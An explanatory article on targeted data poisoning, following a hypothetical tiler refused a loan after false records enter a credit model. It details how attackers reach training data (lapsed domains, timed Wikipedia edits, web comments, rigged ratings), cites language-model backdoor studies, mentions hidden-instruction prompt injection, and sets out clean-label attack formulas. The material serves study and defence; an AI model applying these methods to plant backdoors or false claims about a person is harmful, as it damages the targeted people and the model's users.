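# Data poisoning aimed at a person: how injected training data can turn a model against a third party, and what defences offer

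## What it means to poison a model against a person

Data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. It often harms the company that runs the model or the people who use it. It can also harm a person whom the model scores or describes, even if that person neither built the model nor uses it.

In a hypothetical case, Dana Orlic, a self-employed tiler, applies for a loan. Her finances are sound, but the lender refuses her because its scoring model puts her risk of default above the lender's limit. Some months earlier, a stranger had inserted twenty false records into the model's training data, each describing a borrower much like Dana who never repaid the loan. These are poisoned records, training examples that an attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. The setting is realistic enough, since *Manipulating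 Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) tested poisoning attacks on data from loan assessment, health care and real estate.

The example involves four parties. The stranger is the attacker, who may have no access to the model, only some way of getting records into the data. The developer collects the data and trains the model. The lender is the organisation that uses it. Dana is the target, the third party whom the attacker wants the model to judge, describe or expose. The European Union's AI Act separates the last three in much the same way. It calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation using the system a "deployer", in the definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right of the "affected person" to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions. The deployer has to provide that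 explanation. But the lender knows nothing about the twenty records, so even if it answers honestly, it might tell Dana only that borrowers like her tend to default. She usually has no access to the data or the model, and no way to test either.

### How examples become outputs

A training set is a collection of examples. Here each example is a past borrower, with some features (income, trade, postcode) and a label (repaid or defaulted). A classifier is a program that takes the features of a new case and gives a probability for each label. Inside it sit adjustable numbers, the parameters, and training is the procedure that sets them. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the usual recipe: start from random parameters θ, draw a random batch of examples, compute a loss ℓ that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels in the batch,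 and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(batch, θ_old)

Here η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The computer repeats this update many times. A poisoning attacker leaves the procedure unchanged but adds a set of records D_p to the clean set D, so training minimises the loss on both together. The formula does not depend on who supplied a record or whether it is true.

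A very crude scorer shows how few poisoned records an attack can need. Suppose the model finds the past borrowers who resemble the applicant and reports the share who defaulted. Dana resembles 200 past borrowers, of whom 20 defaulted, so the model puts her risk at 10%, below the lender's limit of 15%. Adding the twenty poisoned records, all marked as defaults, makes it 40 out of 220, or about 18%, which puts her over the limit. If the whole training set holds 100,000 borrowers, 10,000 of whom defaulted, the same records move the overall default rate only from 10.00% to 10.02%. Real scoring models combine evidence from near and far records in more complicated ways, and a capable attacker treats the choice of records as an optimisation problem. Still, a few records can greatly change the predictions for one small group of similar people while barely affecting anyone else's.

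A language model, the system behind a chatbot, learns from text by a similar procedure. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text (pretraining), then on a smaller, chosen set that teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions (fine-tuning). A poisoned record might be a web page stating that Dana Orlic went bankrupt. Training on that page makes the words "went bankrupt" a little more probable after her name.

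### Four aims

In a 2020 paper, Jagielski and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by the cases in which the attacker wants to change the model's output and those in which the attacker wants to leave it alone.

An attacker may want the model to perform worse on everything. The literature calls this availability poisoning, or indiscriminate poisoning in the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022). It is poorly suited to harming one person because it is easy to notice. The US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, since overall accuracy drops, and the developer has its own reasons to investigate.

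Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for one chosen case and leaves the others as they were. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) model this as a game. The adversary sees the training sample and the single case on which the model will be tested, and may alter a fixed share of the sample. The learner then trains on the altered sample and wins only if it gets that case right. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require more of the attacker, who must produce one particular wrong answer without changing any other prediction. An attack that does this has almost no effect on overall accuracy, so a test of overall accuracy is unlikely to reveal it.

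An attack on a group, or subpopulation, falls between these two. It targets cases that are close together by some measure of similarity. With only 126 added examples, Jagielski and colleagues drove an image classifier to a 74% error rate on one such group, while its accuracy on the rest stayed similar to that of a clean model. The attacker need not know the exact case in advance, since the effect extends to new members of the group. Dana's attacker in fact mounted an attack of this kind. The twenty records raise the estimate for every borrower who resembles her, so other tilers in her postcode may be refused too. This collateral damage is also a risk to a careful attacker, because a cluster of odd refusals is easier to notice than one.

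The remaining aim is a backdoor, a hidden learned behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a word or a visual mark, appears in the input. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. When the target is a person, though, the attacker may not have to tamper with the input, because if the trigger is her name, every form and question about her already contains it.

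### The chain from record to harm

Dana lost her loan because the poisoned records entered the training set, they changed the trained model, her application reached that model, and the lender acted on the score. An attacker can fail at any of these four steps.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text left in the public comment sections of web pages would end up in training data. They simulated the insertions on saved pages instead of posting to live sites. About 3.4% of sampled pages carried comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the filters that developers use to clean web text passed 5.5% of those. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, or one or two successes per thousand pages. The figure worries Graf and colleagues because an attacker can make up for the low odds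 by posting many comments.

Poisoned data that enters a training set does not always have the intended effect. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on an image classifier, trying to make it misclassify each of 100 pictures of aeroplanes as each of nine other things. The attacker knew the clean training data and the model's design, and could poison 1% of the data. The average attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the trained model gives the output the attacker wanted, was 78.94%, but results varied widely. About 59% of the attacks worked in every trial, and 17% worked in fewer than four trials out of ten. Pictures that clean models classified correctly throughout training tended to be harder to attack. If credit scoring behaves similarly, an applicant near the cutoff is much more vulnerable than one far from it.

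Later training can also remove most of the effect of poisoning. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival. In their largest model, at the highest dose, this raised the preference for that company by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points of the increase remained after fine-tuning on clean instructions. Their models were small by current standards (at most 1.3 billion parameters), but the effect faded more in the larger ones.

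The person's case also has to reach the poisoned model. Dana might apply elsewhere, or the lender might have replaced the model by then. With a language model, it also matters what somebody asks. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", a thousand per fact. In direct tests, the models rated the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. But when a fixed rule used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards, it picked the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matching truthful training. This is not very reassuring, because in one model the accuracy of the picks fell by 26.4 points while the planted answer gained only 10.3, so most of the extra errors were ones that nobody had planted. A falsehood about a person might likewise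 do damage the attacker never intended.

Finally, someone must act on the output. People often name human review as the safeguard at this point, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The jobs were hypothetical, the bias was racial and no poisoning was involved, so applying the result to credit decisions is a guess. Still, reviewers who follow a bias across a whole shortlist seem unlikely to catch a single bad score.

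### Poison rate and poison count

The twenty records against Dana give a poison count of 20, the number of poisoned records, and a poison rate of 0.02%, their share of the training data. Because training sets keep growing, it matters which of the two determines whether an attack succeeds. If the rate does, larger training sets protect people, because the same number of poisoned records makes up a smaller share.

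Theoretical work has mostly focused on the poison rate. In the game that Chornomaz and colleagues analyse, the extra error that an adversary can force on the best possible learner grows roughly as √(dη), where η is now the poison rate and d measures how flexible the family of models is. Cutting the rate to a quarter would halve that extra error. Ordinary training is not the best possible learner, however, and experiments on backdoors suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens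 for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference in rate.

Even the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data may not together show how strong an attack is. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples in which a user called Michael asks for number sequences. The answers contained only numbers, but came from a model instructed to write only in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples with other names or no name, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The clean data made the attack stronger, although the number of poisoned examples stayed the same and their share of the data fell sharply. The researchers suggest an explanation based on simple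 regression. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training on these alone gives no basis for linking the odd behaviour to the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name make it possible to separate the two.

Both experiments give reason to doubt that a small percentage of poisoned data is safe, though answering in German is harmless and neither experiment planted a false belief about anyone. Dana's twenty records were a tiny share of 100,000, but they had to outweigh only the records of the 200 borrowers who resembled her.

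### Four things that look the same from outside

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about Dana, and it replies that she went bankrupt in 2019. Poisoned training data or any of three other causes could produce that reply, and Dana cannot tell from the reply alone which one is responsible.

The model may have invented it. A language model produces probable text, and a probable sentence about a self-employed tiler can be false without any document ever having contained it. One might hope to recognise inventions by their inconsistency, on the thought that a planted claim would come back every time. The bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu speaks against this. They trained models on misleading Facebook posts about mass arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 fires, and the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. After training on neutral text, the models still did so in 1 of 36. So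 a trained-in claim may surface less than half the time, and a similar claim may surface with no false training behind it. Separating the two takes many answers and a comparison model, or else a look at the training data. (The posts also show that false text can teach a model a falsehood when nobody meant to poison anything. Poisoning requires an attacker.)

The chatbot may have fetched a false web page when someone asked the question. Many systems search the web or a document store before they answer, so a false page can affect the answer without changing the model. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack on such systems that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. Researchers also call this poisoning, which is confusing because the attacker has corrupted the documents the system searches rather than the model.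 Once somebody removes the false page from those documents, the chatbot can no longer draw on it.

Someone may have hidden instructions in text the model reads while it works, such as an instruction in a reference letter to describe the applicant as bankrupt. This is prompt injection, which NIST lists separately from poisoning. The fault is in the letter, and the same model answers normally without it.

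Somebody can also attack a scoring model through evasion, which means changing the application itself, perhaps by a small amount that a clerk would overlook, so that a sound model gives the wrong score. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, distinguishes evasion, which leaves the model uncorrupted, from poisoning, which can have lasting effects on the model's behaviour. Dana could fix an altered application by sending in a correct one. If the model is poisoned, a correct application gets the same refusal each time, at every lender that uses the model, until somebody retrains or repairs it.

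These distinctions apply at the time of a decision but can disappear afterwards. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) assume that developers of a typical system keep fine-tuning the model on data from its daily operation. In such a system, the tampered application or the letter with the hidden line can become training data in the next round.

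## How poisoned data gets into a training set

A stranger can harm Dana through a model only if the false records reach the data that a developer trains on. Most early researchers assumed that an attacker could change the training set and studied what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an outsider with little money could get data into the large collections that developers build from the web, either by buying lapsed domains or by making well-timed Wikipedia edits.

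### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia edits

LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million pictures with captions. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of such collections usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures themselves. Each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy them. The new owner chooses which pictures later downloaders receive, although the captions stay the same. In 2023, $60 was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

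Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each of ten collections to find out whether anyone still downloaded the pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned (their server returned an error message instead). They also replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and the model trained on it misclassified one chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In another test, 1,000 replacements made an image safety filter mark a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe in more than 90% of attempts. The chosen picture could presumably be a photograph of a particular person. Three of the older collections pair faces with names, mostly those of celebrities, and between 3.7% and 6.5% of their pictures were on expired domains, so a buyer could have put one person's face next to another's name.

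Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, not on the live site. In 2022 the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. A false edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page soon afterwards. In 18 months of edit histories, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit. The researchers used these figures to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

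The researchers made no edits, and they expected bans and editing limits to keep anyone from altering 6.5% of Wikipedia. Those obstacles matter much less to someone who wants to alter a single biography and can try again at the next snapshot.

All these measurements date from 2022 and 2023, when Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used lapsed domains for poisoning. The one suspicious domain they came across belonged to a reseller whose server returned an advertisement in place of every picture. The maintainers of six collections have since published hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader reject any picture that has changed. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one collection, 2.9 million pictures were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

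### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, so Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, which let people add text to pages they don't own. They assumed an attacker who has no access to the model or its training data and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect.

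The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from 200 files of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. On saved copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran a standard program that extracts the readable text from a page's code and discards menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

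The pages then went through the filters that Dolma 3's developers use. Rules about features such as page length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. Language checks kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages that entered them.

Multiplying the three rates gives the 0.13% chance of inclusion mentioned earlier, so an attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the collection must try about n / 0.0013 pages. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tried. Getting that many into the collection would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Most would end at once because the page has no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which an automated program could easily do.

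The filters score whole pages, so a comment's chances of passing depend mostly on the page around it. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, close to the 7.2% for pages with their natural comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback. Some of these comments made false and damaging claims about public figures. The rewriting did not significantly improve their chances of passing. Because the filters score the whole page, a lie about Dana could still get into a training set if it appeared under a well-written article on bathroom tiles.

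The 0.13% is a rough estimate and may be too high, because it treats every page that shows comments as open to the attacker, although some sites require an account or hold new comments for a moderator. In an appendix that uses a different and larger count, about 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) let people post without an account. If the attacker could post only on that share of pages, 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installation of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments.

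The filter rates also come from a single open data pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly. Some also have a language model rewrite web text before training, though in one test about two-thirds of planted opinions survived the rewriting. But a real attacker doesn't have to choose pages at random, because anyone can run the published filters in advance and comment only on pages that pass.

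Graf and colleagues found that advertising fails as a way to plant poisoned text, although an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Three-quarters of the slots held a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. A few slots contained readable text, but it was all automatic topic links from Google and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

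### Ratings and donated conversations

After pretraining, developers train on much smaller datasets, and ordinary users can contribute directly to some of them. Many chatbots let people rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some developers train on the ratings. Although users only rate the answers and don't write them, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can still influence what the model treats as fact. The attacker words a request so that the model gives either a true statement or a false one, with roughly equal probability, and gives the false one a thumbs up when it appears.

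The training formula shows why the odds should be roughly equal. In one method that Hillel and colleagues used, called KTO, each rated answer contributes the loss

1 − σ(fβ(r − z₀)), where r = log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and f is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before this round. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets the strength of the effect, and z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall. Training lowers the loss, so approval makes an answer more probable. The attack therefore works only if the model already gives the false answer sometimes but not always, because the attacker can't approve an answer that never appears, and an answer given every time can't become more probable.

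Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 simulated ratings, 200 of them poisoned to support false statements about an invented animal, the "wag". The model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions before the attack and 65% afterwards. With false financial headlines, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%, and it was still 73% when 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

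The results were much weaker for open questions. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model still gave its original answer in all the smaller experiments. The false claim appeared only after they had poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, and then in 16% of answers. They describe the results of a second training method, DPO, as comparable, but they report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

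So if a landlord asks a chatbot who Dana Orlic is, such an attack probably wouldn't affect the answer. A screening program that makes the model choose between "reliable" and "unreliable" is closer to the test in which the attack worked. Even there the threat is uncertain, because the models tested were small and a company might notice one account sending hundreds of ratings about the same name.

People also contribute whole conversations. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, describe two ways developers collect them. Contributors can submit finished transcripts, such as those shared on the website ShareGPT, which developers used to fine-tune the chatbot Vicuna. An attacker then writes both the question and the answer, and can state a falsehood outright. Developers can also run a chatbot and keep what users type, which is how the collections WildChat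 and LMSYS-Chat-1M came about. The attacker then controls only the questions and has to get the model to produce the falsehood.

Fine-tuning sets often contain only a few thousand examples, so one person can supply a noticeable share. Furukawa and Oprea typically added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 honest ones, about 2% of the total. They designed their attack to extract other contributors' data, not to spread claims, but their results give some idea of how well filters work on donated data. The best detection method they tried missed most of the poisoned examples, with an F1 score of 0.378 (perfect detection scores 1). Those examples resembled ordinary mathematics and coding questions, though, and a crude accusation against a named person might be easier to detect.

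### Shared training and hired labellers

Organisations that cannot pool their records can still train a model together, an arrangement known as federated learning. Each member starts from the same parameters θ, trains on its own records, and sends back only the resulting change in the parameters, Δ_k. A coordinator averages the changes, usually giving each member a weight in proportion to its number of records n_k out of the total n:

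θ_new = θ_old + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

This keeps borrowers' files inside each lender, but it also prevents the coordinator from inspecting the records, so nobody outside the lender that holds a poisoned record can see it. Suppose ten lenders of equal size train a credit model this way. A dishonest employee at one of them controls a tenth of the weight in every update, and all ten lenders then use the poisoned model on Dana. The employee might not need to invent borrowers, because a lender can send a parameter change that no real set of records would have produced.

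Hired labellers are closer to the developer, but many are temporary workers with little stake in the result. They label records, compare answers or write examples. Furukawa and Oprea mention GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems and solutions from human contractors. Someone who only labels records usually cannot choose which ones arrive, so a labeller who wanted to harm Dana would have to wait for cases like hers. A second labeller who sees the same cases may disagree. People who write examples have more freedom because they can choose to write about the target.

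### Public poisoning campaigns

In 2026 some opponents of AI began poisoning data openly. A project called Poison Fountain, launched in January, gives website owners links to hide in their pages (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A crawler that follows such a link collects computer code with deliberate errors. The project's members say on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told the technology news site The Register that they work for major American AI companies.

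The Reddit group r/poisonai also dates from January 2026. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which shortens the name to r/poison. Members post absurd false news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. Their best-known story was the false claim that President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. On 25 June, Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that the AI answers in the search engine DuckDuckGo had presented this as fact.

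Both campaigns aim to cause general damage. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as making future AI systems less useful. Such attacks are availability poisoning, even though the rabies story named two real people.

The DuckDuckGo system much more likely found the Reddit posts in a live search than learned the claim in training. One of the posts gave 7 June as the date of Trump's supposed death, which left less than three weeks to collect the post, train a model on it and release that model. The OECD incident record *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) leaves the cause open, referring to "poisoned training or input data". According to AdNews, the answer appeared to have been corrected by August.

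*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, quotes a technology journalist who spent twenty minutes writing a page of invented claims about being a champion hot-dog eater and put it on a personal website. Leading chatbots repeated the claims less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, the speed again suggests that the claims came from live search rather than training data. Live search may harm an obscure person sooner than poisoned training data would, since a single page was enough, but the harm is also easier to undo.

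None of these reports shows that either campaign has changed a trained model, but the posts could still enter future training data. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". A human reader can recognise the satire, since one post gave Vance's age at death as 205. But the filters that Graf and colleagues ran check properties such as length, repetition, language and writing quality, and a fluent joke can pass all of them.

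### When the target is one person

None of the training experiments above planted claims about a private individual, so the estimates here are extrapolated from their numbers. If a training collection contained ten genuine pages about Dana Orlic, eleven poisoned pages would outnumber them. At Graf and colleagues' rate, the attacker would need about 8,500 attempts and fewer than 300 actual comments. Outnumbering 100,000 genuine pages about a politician would take some 77 million attempts. Graf and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker can more easily saturate languages with little text online. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that attackers may prefer Wikipedia articles that few people edit.

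Outnumbering the accurate documents may not be enough, though. A model might learn almost nothing about a name that occurs in twenty-one documents out of billions, whether most of them are true or false. Dana's obscurity makes it easier to dominate what is written about her, but the attacker may need many more pages than that takes before the model retains anything about her.

A lender's private records are much harder to reach. Comments and Wikipedia edits don't affect a credit model trained on past borrowers. An attacker who tried to add twenty false borrowers through ordinary applications would have to obtain twenty loans under identities resembling Dana's, default on every one, and wait months for the lender to record the defaults. A dishonest employee, a company that sells data to the lender, or another member of a shared training scheme could add false records much more easily.

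An employer's records are somewhat more exposed, because anyone can send in a job application. But the employer decides whom to hire and later rates their work, so the applicant supplies the features of a record but not its label. If the employer uses a general-purpose language model to read applications, an attacker can use the web routes without touching the employer's own data, because the model carries over whatever it learned about Dana in pretraining.

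## Changing a scoring model's decision about one person

Suppose a dishonest employee can add records to a lender's files and wants the lender to refuse Dana Orlic's next application. How many false records this takes depends on how the lender's scoring model uses past cases to make a decision. For one very simple model, counting is enough to find the number.

### A vote among five neighbours

This lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers. When someone applies, its program finds the five past borrowers most similar to the applicant in characteristics such as income, trade and debts, and approves the applicant if most of them repaid. Researchers call this a K-nearest-neighbours classifier, here with K = 5. Dana's four closest neighbours repaid their loans and the fifth defaulted, so the lender approves her.

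The employee now invents three borrowers who defaulted and gives them figures closer to Dana's than those of any real borrower. The first pushes the fifth neighbour off the list, but that neighbour had defaulted too, so the vote stays at 4 to 1 to approve. The second pushes out a borrower who repaid, which makes it 3 to 2. The third pushes out another, and the vote becomes 3 to 2 to refuse. Three records in 10,000 is a poison rate of 0.03%. Applicants with none of the invented borrowers among their own five neighbours get the same decision as before.

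If the employee can change existing records, marking two of the four good borrowers as defaulters is also enough to make the vote 3 to 2 against Dana. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) gives the general rule that one poisoned record can change at most one neighbour, so it takes at most one vote from the leading side and adds at most one to the other. Dana's lead of three votes is therefore safe against any single poisoned record, and an applicant with all five votes is safe against any two.

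Poisoned records far from the target can also change the decision, by changing the value of K that the developer derives from the data. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) calls this indirect influence. If K rose from five to nine, and Dana's sixth to ninth neighbours had all defaulted, the vote would go 5 to 4 against her without any false records near her.

### One false copy in five kinds of model

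Lenders can choose from many more elaborate models, and some of them are almost as easy to turn. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the crudest possible attack on 30 public datasets with two possible labels. For each target, Alparslan replaced one random row of the data with an exact copy of the target's row carrying the wrong label. The tables held at most 2,400 rows. This is how often the single copy reversed a prediction that had been correct:

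| Model | How it decides | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows | 98.7% |
| TabPFN | Pretrained on other tables; reads the labelled rows when it makes a prediction | 65% |
| TabICL | As TabPFN, with a different internal design | 53% |
| CatBoost | Adds up decision trees, each correcting the ones before | 52% |
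| Logistic regression | Weighs each feature and adds up the results | 1.8% |

The same copy with the correct label reversed only one prediction in the whole study, so the damage came from the label.

The two extremes plausibly result from how the models work. Each tree in a random forest usually trains on a random sample of the data, which has about a 63% chance of including any given row. A fully grown tree whose sample includes the false copy gives Dana the copy's label, so roughly 63% of the trees vote for that label, which is a majority. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, shared by all applicants. The false copy can change Dana's score only by changing those weights, and it has little effect on them because they are also fitted to thousands of other rows.

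TabPFN's prediction is a weighted vote over the rows of the table, so Alparslan could see how much weight each row had. In the cases that flipped, the false copy had only 31% of the weight on average, but the share held by genuine rows with the same label had risen from 11% to 45%. In Dana's case, one invented defaulter would make the real defaulters count for more against her.

A false row can also take effect sooner with TabPFN and TabICL. A model that needs training isn't affected until somebody retrains it, but these two read the table when they make a prediction. If a lender connects them to its live records, an employee could add the false row after Dana applies and delete it after the refusal.

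The attacker in this study had to know every figure in the target's row, and an exact copy is the easiest kind of poisoned record to find. Alparslan also chose datasets on which TabPFN and TabICL performed well, so the percentages aren't a general rate. In both models, a single false copy flipped none of the seventeen targets that had a genuine duplicate with the correct label.

### The two-level problem

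An attacker who wants to do better than a copy faces a general problem, which Xu and colleagues write in a form close to this:

choose D_p to minimise ℓ((x_t, y_p); θ\*), where θ\* = argmin_θ ℓ(D ∪ D_p; θ)

As before, D is the genuine training data, D_p the set of poisoned records (which must stay small), θ the model's parameters and ℓ the loss. The target's features are x_t, and y_p is the label the attacker wants the model to give the target, here "will default". "Argmin" means the value that makes the expression smallest, so θ\* is the model that fits the genuine and poisoned records together as well as possible. The second half of the line is the developer's ordinary training. The first half is the attacker's aim, which is to make the trained model's loss on the wrong label for Dana as small as possible.

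This is difficult because the attacker chooses D_p but not θ\*, which results from training. To test one candidate set of records, the attacker has to train a whole model, and finding out which small change to a record would help requires tracing its effect through every step of that training. Researchers have done this for simple models such as logistic regression. For deep neural networks, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, call this intractable. By their calculation, even MetaPoison, an earlier method that traces only a few steps, takes as much computing as about 8,900 passes through the training data.

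As Geiping and colleagues point out, an attacker can avoid this problem by adding the target to the training data with the wrong label. The attacker's loss then becomes one of the terms that training reduces anyway. But someone checking the labels might notice, so much of the research on targeted poisoning concerns clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned record has a label that looks correct.

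### Poisoned records with correct labels

Most of this work uses pictures. In a flipped-label attack, the training set contains a picture of a fish labelled "dog". In a clean-label attack, the picture shows a dog and is labelled "dog", but the attacker has altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. This attacker doesn't need to control the labelling, and can put the picture online, wait for a developer to collect it, and let an honest labeller label it correctly.

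**Feature collision** was the method of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. A neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes among those numbers. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture b of a dog and looks for a picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

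where t is the target picture, a fish, and f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for x. The first term brings the poisoned picture close to the fish in the network's features. The second keeps it looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. When the developer trains the last layer, the boundary has to move so that the poisoned picture falls on the dog side, and the nearby fish usually ends up there too.

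In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, a single poisoned picture made the model misclassify its target in all 1,099 attempts, each with a different target, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network. The developer retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801) and so could fit any labels. When the researchers retrained every layer of another network, its early layers changed until the poisoned picture's features again resembled those of its own class, and the picture no longer changed how the target was classified. The attack then took about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target, and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

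Feature collision also tends to fail if the developer uses a different network from the attacker's, because two pictures that are close in one network's features may be far apart in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced a method called convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures in feature space. If a straight boundary puts all of them on the dog side, it also puts everything between them there, including the target. But the search for these pictures stops as soon as the target is just inside the region between them, so the target can fall outside that region in a slightly different network.

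**Bullseye polytope** puts the target in the middle. With k poisoned pictures p₁ to p_k, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, minimise the distance between the target's features and the plain average of the poisoned ones,

‖f(t) − (1/k) Σ f(p_j)‖²

The attackers scale this distance by the size of the target's features and add it up over several substitute networks, since they don't know the developer's network. Fixing the target at the average also removes the slowest part of the search, so making ten poisoned pictures took seven minutes, compared with about ten hours for the convex polytope method.

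**Gradient matching**, the method of Geiping and colleagues, works on the training steps themselves. The attacker computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move for the model to mislabel the target, then adjusts the poisoned pictures until training on them pushes the parameters the same way. Write g_t for the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and g_p for the sum of the gradients on the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

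1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

which is 0 when the two directions agree and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues prove that a training step lowers the attacker's loss too, provided that the overall training direction agrees well enough with the attacker's and the step is small enough. They can't guarantee that this agreement will last throughout training, since they adjust the pictures for only one set of parameters. In the training run they measured, it did last.

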